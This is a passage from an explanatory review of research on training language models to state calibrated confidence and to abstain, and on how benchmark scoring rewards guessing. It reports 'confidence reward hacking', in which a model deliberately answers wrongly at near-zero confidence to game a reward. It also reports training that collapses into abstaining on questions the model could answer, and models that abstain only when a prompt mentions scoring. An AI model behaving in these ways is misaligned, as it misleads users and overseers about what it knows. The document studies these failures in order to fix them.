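Calibration error fell on HotpotQA, but only because the model got more answers right. After training, calibration error equaled the share of wrong answers on both tests (37% and 46%), and AUROC was at chance. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same scores. On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse.

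Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, avoid this problem by counting only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO and tested it on a 2024 competition. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence error rose from 0.312 to 0.362, although its accuracy improved.

A correctness-only reward favours always giving the most likely answer. Suppose a model's evidence supports one date with 60% probability and another with 40%. If it gives each date in proportion to its probability, it is right 52% of the time, but if it always gives the likelier date, it is right 60% of the time. Training for correctness therefore makes a model's repeated answers to the same question more alike, which removes a sign of doubt that researchers could otherwise measure. The reward does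 nothing to preserve variety among correct replies, but a model that spread its probability over several of them would still receive the same reward as one that always gave the same correct reply. Ma and colleagues' claim that the best possible solution puts all the probability on a single correct reply is therefore too strong.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight rewards on three small models that stated a confidence during training. The correctness-only reward generally produced the most overconfident models. The exception was Qwen3 4B on one mathematics dataset, where many badly formatted replies distorted the results. The correctness-only reward ignores the stated confidence, so in theory it favours neither high nor low values. It therefore does not correct a model that already tends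 to state high confidence. The other rewards included a confidence term.

### Why reasoning can still improve confidence

Other evidence appears to point the opposite way. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that do not reason at length. Across six datasets, the reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, for example, R1 Distill Qwen 32B had a calibration error of 0.042, against 0.129 for Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, although their accuracy was nearly the same.

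The published results for Qwen3 in thinking mode match those for another model, QwQ, in every column of the two main results tables. This is probably a copying error, so the comparison between Qwen3's thinking and non-thinking modes is unreliable. The other five models still support the general finding.

The researchers traced the improvement to the model's reasoning as it answers. When they edited R1 Distill's reasoning to remove alternatives and changes of direction, its calibration error on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161. Removing only the model's assessment of its own confidence raised the error to 0.063. They also put three examples of this exploratory reasoning in the prompts of ordinary chat models. Without further training, GLM-4 32B's calibration error fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.80.

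These results are compatible with correctness-only rewards harming calibration, because the studies changed different things. Yoon and colleagues mostly compared answers with and without extended reasoning, which can reveal a rival answer or a failed check that justifies lower confidence. Damani and colleagues compared the same model before and after training with a particular reward. They also tested reasoning and training together by asking the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. On the six other datasets, this reduced calibration error from 0.46 to 0.39, about the level before training, whereas a reward that included a confidence term reduced it to 0.21.

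Stating confidence on request is also different from choosing to abstain. A perfectly calibrated model that had learned to maximise a correctness-only reward would still answer when it was only 5% confident, because a small chance of reward is better than the zero reward for abstaining. It would state its low confidence if a user asked, but otherwise it would give a confident-sounding answer that was usually wrong. This could explain why R1 Distill models do well in the tests by Yoon and colleagues but badly in AbstentionBench, which does not ask for a confidence level and contains many questions with no right answer.

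### Results from 2026

Newer models still abstain too rarely when a question lacks information. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that leading models solved most complete problems in its tests but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of the incomplete ones. The figures date from May 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. The results also do not isolate the effect of rewarding only correct answers, because companies train these models in many other ways as well.

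*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (September 2026) compared reasoning models with their instruction-tuned versions. The instruction-tuned models did better at abstaining than at answering, mainly because of results from four of the six pairs, whereas the reasoning models tended to do worse at abstaining. Some of this difference could come from reasoning models being better at answering, not worse at abstaining. The reasoning models also wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. Rewarding more efficient reasoning improved their abstention.

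The models often seem to detect missing information even when they don't abstain. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap*, two open reasoning models detected missing information more often than they abstained, even after further training with GRPO. *AbstentionOPSD* (November 2026) found that ten steps of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output, restored abstention in a reasoning model without changing its internal detection of missing premises. This agrees with the earlier evidence from *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. Little training may therefore be enough to restore abstention on questions with missing premises. It is less clear whether this would work when the question is sound but the model lacks a fact, such as someone's birthday.

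## Rewards that pay for accurate confidence

Under a correctness-only reward, a model gains nothing by adding "I am about 5% sure" to a guessed birthday. Developers can change this by making the reward depend on the confidence that the model states. The best-known version is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani and colleagues introduced in July 2025. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

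reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score of that one answer. A right answer earns 0.99 at 90% confidence but only about 0.10 at 5% confidence. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence and almost nothing at 5%.

### Why the best confidence is the true probability

If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is

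p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The model maximises this by stating q = p, which makes the subtracted square zero. Its average reward is then p², so an answer that is more likely to be right still gets a higher reward on average. Suppose the model's evidence gives one date a 60% chance and another 40%. Stating the likelier date with 60% confidence gets an average reward of 0.36, while stating the other with 40% confidence gets 0.16.

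The separate reward for correctness is essential. Without it, a model that states its true probability p of being correct receives −p(1 − p) on average. This is −0.21 when p is 30%, but 0 when the answer is certain to be wrong. The model could therefore raise its reward by replying "Unknown" with 0% confidence whenever it isn't sure, which would make its confidence perfectly calibrated but its answers useless.

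Even with the correctness term, the reward provides little incentive to improve on hard questions, because p² is almost flat near zero. Raising the chance of a right answer from 1% to 2% adds 0.0003 to the expected reward, while raising it from 90% to 91% adds 0.018. Che and colleagues therefore recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier term. If correctness has twice the weight, the expected reward becomes p + p², and each extra percentage point of accuracy adds at least 0.01.

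### Squared and logarithmic scores

Developers could replace the Brier score with another proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, and a model again does best by stating its true probability. The two scores differ most in how heavily they penalize confident errors.

| Confidence stated in a wrong answer | Squared penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
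|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 1.00 | 6.91 |

The logarithmic score gives a model a much stronger incentive to distinguish 99% from 99.9%. But its penalty has no upper limit, so a bonus of 1 for correctness may not outweigh it. Tan and colleagues calculate that under correctness plus the logarithmic score, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right would get a higher reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero. They call this confidence reward hacking. Doubling the squared penalty creates the same problem when the chance of being right is below 50%. With the logarithmic score, developers can prevent it by reducing the score's weight to about 0.19 and limiting stated confidences to between about 0.5% and 99.5%.

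### Results against correctness-only training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B with each reward, once on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, many of which lacked paragraphs needed to answer them, and once on 15,000 mathematics problems.

| Training questions | Test | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Correctness-only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
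| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | Correctness-only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Three mathematics datasets | Correctness-only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | Three mathematics datasets | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

RLCR removed most of the calibration error on the kinds of questions used in training and lowered accuracy by less than a point. It also made the model's stated confidence useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC well above chance. On the six other datasets, the model's confidence still separated correct from incorrect answers about as well, but its calibration error was seven times as large as on HotpotQA.

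Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from extra reasoning. The RLCR model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a confidence. When the researchers told it to skip this analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. That was still far below the 0.34 of the model trained only for correctness, which did write the analysis. Skipping the analysis also cut the average reply from 249 tokens to 113.

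An alternative is to keep the correctness-only reward and train a second model to predict which answers are right. On mathematics, this approach matched RLCR's calibration error and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78. On the six datasets outside HotpotQA, it did worse than RLCR, with a calibration error of 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.58. It also requires running two large models. RLCR has a flaw too, because on unfamiliar datasets the confidences that the RLCR-trained model gave to mutually exclusive answers to one question often added up to more than 100%.

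In July 2026, Tan and colleagues compared a wider set of rewards on three small models. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B after training. The first three columns cover questions of medium difficulty, and the last covers the standard version of HotpotQA.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath-103K | HotpotQA, two sources removed | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 75.5% | 39.4% | 42.5% | 65.7% |
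| Squared score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + squared score (RLCR) | 74.8% | 38.0% | 41.8% | 65.0% |
| Correctness + 2 × squared score | 75.2% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 65.1% |
| Correctness + logarithmic score | 69.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 64.7% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × logarithmic score | 74.3% | 40.6% | 42.0% | 65.4% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 74.6% | 22.6% | 40.0% | 64.4% |

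The calibration-only rewards failed on every dataset, as the theory predicts, and some of the trained models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the squared score doubled, the model gave up mainly on hard questions. Compared with correctness-only training, its accuracy on HotpotQA with two sources removed was 16% lower on easy questions and 54% lower on hard ones, in relative terms.

The theory predicts which behavior a reward encourages, but models do not always learn that behavior. Doubling the squared score did no visible harm on BigMath or standard HotpotQA. The Brier-log hybrid gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It offers no incentive to answer wrongly, yet accuracy on DeepMath-103K fell well below the correctness-only level. On BigMath, both the hybrid and the RLCR reward produced well-calibrated models.

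### Rewards for abstaining

When a model states its confidence, users decide whether to rely on the answer. A three-outcome reward trains the model to decide whether to answer at all. The reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above L/(1 + L).

This reward is closely related to RLCR. For a threshold t, it can be rescaled so that a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. A model with confidence q should then answer at every threshold below q. Adding up its rewards over those thresholds and doubling the total gives

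2 × ∫₀^q (y − t) dt = 2qy − q² = y − (q − y)²

which is the RLCR reward, as He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, prove. RLCR therefore trains a model for all thresholds at once, whereas a fixed penalty trains it for one.

Wei and colleagues, whose TruthRL method uses a penalty of 1, also compared it with fine-tuning on "I don't know" labels, which they gave to every training question the model got wrong in all 256 attempts. Without retrieved documents, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 47% of test questions after fine-tuning and 49% after reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model got 20% of all questions right and 34% wrong, while the model trained with TruthRL got 31% right and 21% wrong. Since the two abstained about equally often, reinforcement learning must have led the model to abstain on more of the questions it would otherwise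 have got wrong. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning responds to what the model can currently do. During training, abstention became more common on questions where the sampled replies included errors but no right answer, and less common where at least one reply was right.

A penalty of 1 is too low for a task where one error outweighs ten right answers. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, therefore trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B for each penalty, using logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The copy trained without a penalty got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. The copies trained with penalties of 1 to 5 got fewer than 2% wrong, and they abstained on 60–95% of hard puzzles but only 5–10% of easy ones.

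They repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on difficult mathematics problems. The scores below, calculated from the published percentages, are the points each copy would earn per 100 problems under different penalties.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 89 | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 88 | 81 | 25 |
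| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 63 | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors while losing one right answer per 100 problems. A penalty of 10 removed more errors but also lost about 26 right answers per 100, which makes sense only when errors are very harmful.

A developer who owns several such copies can also combine them. Mohamadi and colleagues passed each puzzle to the most cautious copy first, then to less cautious ones until one answered. This method reached 88.1% accuracy with an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle. But the last copy almost never abstains, so users lose most of the protection that abstention offers.

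### When the learning signal vanishes

With a penalty of 20, the puzzle model learned to abstain on everything. It nearly did the same with a penalty of 10, abstaining on 97% of easy puzzles around training step 80, but that rate fell back to 10% by step 300.

The advantages GRPO assigns to eight replies to one question show why a model can get stuck. The last column gives the advantages after the usual division by the standard deviation.

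| Replies in the group | Advantages, penalty of 1 | Advantages, penalty of 9 | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 abstentions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 right, 4 wrong | +1 and −1 | +5 and −5 | +1 and −1 with either penalty |
| 4 abstentions, 4 wrong | +0.5 and −0.5 | +4.5 and −4.5 | +1 and −1 with either penalty |

If all eight replies are abstentions, every advantage is zero, and the model cannot learn that an answer would have been right. When a model abstains 99.9% of the time, more than 99% of its groups consist entirely of abstentions. The model also learns nothing if all eight replies are wrong, however large the penalty, because there is no abstention to compare them with. A group of right and wrong answers helps the model choose between answers, but it still contains no abstention to reinforce.

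Che and colleagues showed how this can stop a model from answering questions it would get right. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering fell from almost 100% to below 1% on 500 easy questions outside the training set. When the researchers forced the model to answer these questions, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

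The hard questions caused the collapse. When the researchers removed those questions' influence on the reward signal in a control run, the median probability of answering stayed at almost 100%. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly but began answering again after more than 6,000 steps. Researchers who stopped a run early might mistake a temporary collapse for a permanent one.

Their remedy is to make the model answer every question during training, reward both correctness and accurate confidence, and apply an abstention threshold only after training. Since the model never abstains in training, it cannot get stuck abstaining. When correctness had twice the weight of the Brier term, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and its Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The researchers read confidence from the model's internal state with a simple trained predictor,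 so they did not test whether the model would write accurate confidences in its replies.

### Putting the target in the prompt

Training a separate model for every penalty is expensive, and a user may want different levels of caution for different questions. He and colleagues instead train one model to follow a confidence target given in the prompt. If the target t is 0.9, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. In the basic reward, the penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t), so a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9.

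An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, used this reward, but its error rate hardly changed with the target. In another earlier attempt, Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on varying penalties, but it responded only weakly to the penalty given in the prompt. They suggested that a small model lacks the capacity to learn several levels of caution at once.

He and colleagues found a simpler explanation in the last column of the table above. Most groups in their training runs contained only one or two different rewards. A group with one reward gives no signal, and in a group with two, dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages the same whatever the target. Only groups containing right answers, wrong answers and abstentions kept the target's effect on the size of the reward, and these groups were rare and became rarer during training.

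One fix is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, but the penalty for an error then becomes very large at high targets. At a target of 99%, the penalty is 99, so a few questions with that target can dominate a training step. He and colleagues therefore multiply all the rewards for a target t by (1 − t)ᵇ. This scales every outcome for that target equally, so it doesn't change when the model should answer. They raise b from 0 to 1 during training, which shrinks the penalty at a 90% target from 9 to 0.9. With b fixed at 0, abstention rates fluctuated sharply, and with b fixed at 1, the model hardly distinguished between targets.

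They trained two Qwen3 models on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions and called the method RLEC. The table shows averages over eight benchmarks. Shortfall is how far accuracy on answered questions fell below a target t, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 90%, with no credit for exceeding a target. For the score, a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. For RLCR, the researchers discarded answers whose stated confidence was below the target.

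| Model | Training | Accuracy when answering everything | Shortfall (lower is better) | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Correctness-only | 47.1% | 0.151 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3 4B | RLCR | 46.4% | 0.156 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3 4B | RLEC | 46.6% | 0.114 | 0.153 |
| Qwen3 30B | Correctness-only | 52.3% | 0.130 | 0.088 |
| Qwen3 30B | RLCR | 52.1% | 0.092 | 0.146 |
| Qwen3 30B | RLEC | 52.4% | 0.083 | 0.188 |

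One model can therefore learn several levels of caution, with little effect on its ability to answer. Neither method is clearly better, since RLCR scored higher in the smaller model and RLEC in the larger one. RLEC allows finer control, because the model's behaviour changed smoothly with targets one percentage point apart, while the RLCR model stated confidences only in steps of 10 points.

Setting a target accuracy does not guarantee that the model will reach it. When the researchers raised the target from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, but its accuracy on answered questions reached only about 81%. The gap between target and accuracy was much wider on SimpleQA Verified, a set of obscure factual questions. RLEC improved the larger model's score on that set from −0.309 to −0.132, which is still worse than abstaining on every question, and the shortfall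 hardly moved, from 0.372 to 0.368. The model abstained more often, but the answers it gave were almost as unreliable as before. A user who asked for Kalai's birthday with a 90% target could not assume that any date the model gave was 90% likely to be right.

### Training a separate selector

Developers can also leave the answering model unchanged and train another component to decide which answers users see. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested both approaches with Qwen3-14B. They trained the model with four reinforcement learning recipes, running each three times on 504 TriviaQA questions with a confidence threshold in the prompt. Separately, they trained a selector, an additional set of parameters that predicts whether a proposed answer is right, on 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions. The system showed an answer only if the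 predicted probability exceeded the threshold.

The table averages results at thresholds of 65% and 85%, scored as in the previous table. NQ-Open is a second set of factual questions, which the researchers did not use in training. The reinforcement learning row shows the recipe with the highest score.

| Method | TriviaQA answered | Wrong among answers | Score | NQ-Open answered | Wrong among answers | Score |
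|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Original model's P(True), recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector accepted more answers than the recalibrated P(True) score did, and fewer of them were wrong. The improvement appeared in all three training runs.

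All four reinforcement learning recipes scored much better than the original model with the threshold in its prompt. The researchers call their results inconclusive, which refers to the differences between recipes, because the study could not establish whether particular changes helped. For example, making the reward depend on the requested threshold raised the average score by 0.036, but the 99% interval ran from −0.022 to 0.084, and the score fell in one of the three runs. The weak signal described above may partly explain this. With this scoring, if every sampled reply is an answer, raising the threshold lowers all the rewards equally, and subtracting the group average cancels the change.

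The selector learned from about four times as many questions as reinforcement learning did, which makes the two harder to compare. On unfamiliar data from NQ-Open, every method, including the selector, scored below zero, so a system that always abstained would have done better. Automatic grading errors explain some of this, since a review of 150 sampled replies found 40 right answers that the grader had marked wrong. Even after correcting those labels, the researchers could not show that the selector scored above zero.

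### Confidence and abstention outside the training data

Trained confidence is consistently less reliable on new kinds of questions. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what ten small open models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model predicted its chance of answering correctly before it answered, and training reduced the squared error of this prediction. The test questions came from topics absent from the training set.

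Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, but the researchers read the trained prediction from the models' internal states instead of their stated confidence, so part of the gain may come from the change of method.

They then asked whether the predictions followed accuracy or merely consistency. They defined accuracy as the probability that a model gave to the right option, and consistency as

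consistency = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when they are spread evenly. The two can differ greatly. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others, including the right one, its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88.

On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the training and test topics were much more alike, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed accuracy on other arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine. Across all the tests, the further a question was from the training data,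 the more closely confidence followed consistency.

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can learn from experience that it is bad at certain kinds of arithmetic, but that this knowledge doesn't help it with medicine. It can use how sharply its probability concentrates on one option as a signal for any question. This explanation would also account for RLCR's higher calibration error on unfamiliar datasets, though nobody has tested that directly. If it is right, calibration training may do little about consistent errors, such as DeepSeek's miscounting of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", unless the training data includes similar questions. The study covered only multiple-choice questions that models answered without reasoning. Reasoning might expose some of these errors, since a model that spells out the word could notice its mistake.

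Trained abstention can also depend on the wording of the prompt. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for "I don't know" and 0 for an error, so answering earns more on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 10%. After this training, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 65.9% to 28.9%, and its right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%.

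In a further experiment, only half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers removed the instruction from all the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero, perhaps because it had rarely tried "I don't know" on training prompts without the instruction, so the reward had nothing to reinforce there. Wang and colleagues advise developers to put the instruction in the system prompt, the text placed before every conversation. Damani and colleagues asked for a confidence estimate in every test prompt, so it is unknown whether an RLCR model would express uncertainty in an ordinary conversation.

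## How benchmark scoring rewards guessing

A developer can reward abstention in training and still release a model that guesses. Suppose two versions of a chatbot both answer the same 60 questions correctly on a 100-question test. The first abstains on the other 40. The second guesses at them and gets 4 right, so it scores 64% against the first version's 60%. A developer who picks the higher-scoring version will release the second, even though it gave 36 wrong answers and the first gave none.

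In this example, the test score acts as an objective because the developer uses it to decide which version to keep, even though it isn't part of the training loss. Developers select methods for reducing hallucination in the same way. A method that works by making a model abstain often lowers accuracy, which gives them a reason to drop it.

The incentive to guess is the same as under a correctness-only reward, but it is harder to tell how strongly developers respond to it. In a 2025 summary of their work, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations". Companies also publish little about how they choose between versions of a model, so outside researchers cannot easily separate the effects of benchmarks from those of training rewards.

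### Credit for abstention in popular benchmarks

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks to find out how common this kind of scoring is. Eight came from HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, two leaderboards that combine existing tests. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, have their own leaderboards.

| Benchmarks | What they test | Credit for "I don't know" |
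|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, GPQA | Multiple-choice questions | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | Competition mathematics | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard, MuSR | Reasoning | None |
| SWE-bench | Repairing real software | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in dozens of fields | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions about format | None intended |
| WildBench | Requests from real users | Some, but possibly less than for a false answer |

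WildBench is the only one of these benchmarks that gives any credit for answering "I don't know", and even its scoring may favour guessing. A language model grades each reply from 1 to 10. Under the grading instructions, a reply that does not help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, and that description could fit "I don't know". A fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

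The survey cannot show what share of all benchmarks reward guessing, because it covers only ten, which the researchers chose for their influence. Some tests do credit abstention. For example, HELM's separate safety leaderboard includes questions about who committed a crime where the correct answer is that nobody can tell, because the question gives no evidence. But developers focus mostly on the main leaderboards. The researchers found several of the ten benchmarks in Google's and OpenAI's reports on their models.

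Humanity's Last Exam also requires models to state their confidence and reports their calibration error, which was above 70% for most models at the time of the survey. Kalai and colleagues argue that calibration error cannot replace a measure of hallucination. A model that always answered wrongly with 0% confidence would have no calibration error, while one that always answered correctly with 0% confidence would have the worst possible error. The 0% confidence would at least warn users of the first model, but some might ignore it, and a developer might prefer the model to withhold such answers.

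### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

Developers often use accuracy as the main SimpleQA score, although the test's designers did not intend this. Kalai and colleagues used its 4,326 questions to compare two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. They first asked the questions without explaining the scoring, then added an instruction that the model should make its best guess because only fully correct answers would earn credit.

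| Model | Information about scoring | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. An earlier OpenAI test had a similar result: o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini was more accurate. It therefore scored lower in the ordinary test because it abstained more often, not because it had less knowledge.

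GPT-5-mini also seems to have abstained on the questions it was more likely to get wrong. When told to guess, it gave about 6 more right answers per 100 questions and 56 more wrong ones. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it had chosen to give.

GPT-5-mini was still not cautious enough for a test that subtracts a point for each error. Without being told how answers would be scored, it would have earned about −5 points per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56, while a model that always abstained would have earned 0.

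### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose telling models how a test treats errors and abstentions, as teachers often do with students. They call this an open rubric. A closed-rubric test does not state its scoring, even if it subtracts points for errors.

An open rubric can express the same incentive as a penalty for errors or as partial credit for abstaining. With a penalty, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −L, which sets the threshold for answering at t = L/(1 + L), as in training. With partial credit, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention t and an error 0. Subtracting t from each of these scores and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty rubric's scores of 1, 0 and −L. For example, losing 3 points for an error is equivalent to earning 75% credit for abstaining.

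The researchers tested whether an open rubric would make a simple remedy for hallucination more attractive to developers. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether the answers are consistent. If they are, the system returns the first answer; otherwise, it replies "I don't know". They applied this remedy to SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025. The whole experiment cost an average of about $700 per model.

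The table gives scores per question. The third and fourth columns show the shares of right and wrong answers with a closed rubric. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Remedy | Right, closed rubric | Wrong, closed rubric | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
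| GPT-5 | No | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | No | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

With a closed rubric, the remedy removed about two thirds of the errors in three models and one third in Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With an open rubric, the remedy raised every score.

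The improvement from 0.71 to 0.73 in the "no penalty" column comes from choosing between answers, since abstaining cannot raise accuracy. When the instructions told the models always to guess, the researchers changed the last step of the remedy so that the model picked the better of its two answers. A system that is told how a test is scored can therefore use the same pair of answers to guess well in one test and to abstain in another.

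Subtracting points for errors would have favoured the remedy even with a closed rubric, which doesn't tell models how they are scored. With a penalty of 1, the remedy raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the rule mainly makes the scores fairer to models that treat the same question differently. With no information about scoring, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions, and its accuracy was 12 points below GPT-5's. The gap was 4 points when both models were given a rule that rewarded guessing.

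The open rubric also changed the models' behaviour without the remedy. Grok 4's score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the rubric disclosed the penalty. As the penalty for an error increased, the models abstained more in all cases but one.

But they did not abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the remedy scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, even though it was instructed to answer only when more than 75% confident. At a penalty of 9, the threshold is 90%.

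The experiment used one set of short factual questions and did not train any models. It shows that open rubrics would give developers a better reason to adopt this remedy, but not whether developers would adopt it or whether models selected this way would hallucinate less in ordinary conversations.

### Objections to open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues accept the objection that users rarely state a confidence threshold. Someone who asks for Kalai's birthday won't add that a wrong date loses three points. A closed rubric, which doesn't tell the model the penalties, is closer to ordinary use in this respect. With suitable penalties, a closed-rubric test could measure whether a model can judge for itself how much an error matters. Such a test would be hard to design because someone would have to decide how harmful each error is.

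Models could also learn to abstain only when a prompt mentions scoring. Wang, Yang and colleagues saw something similar in their training experiment when they removed the instruction to say "I don't know". A company could put a default penalty in the system prompt, but it would still need to test the model without that prompt, because a high score under a stated rule is weak evidence that the model will be cautious without one.

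Many users would also rather have a guess than a refusal. This is a reason not to set a high penalty for wrong answers in every test, but open rubrics can also set the penalty to zero. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented meaning for an acronym usually does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. They therefore recommend testing the same model at several penalties. A model that scores well at all of them can guess when guesses are welcome and abstain when they are dangerous. Companies must still choose a default for users who express no preference.

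The objection most relevant to expressed uncertainty is that the scoring has only three categories, for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If the date is wrong, "Probably 3 July" loses as many points as "3 July". Hedging therefore doesn't improve a model's score, and selecting models on these scores could favour those that either answer without hedging or decline. Kalai and colleagues call their three-way grading deliberately simple and suggest extending tests to phrases such as "I would guess". A benchmark could also score stated confidence with a proper scoring rule, as RLCR does in training, although that would not show whether the model hedges when nobody asks for a number.

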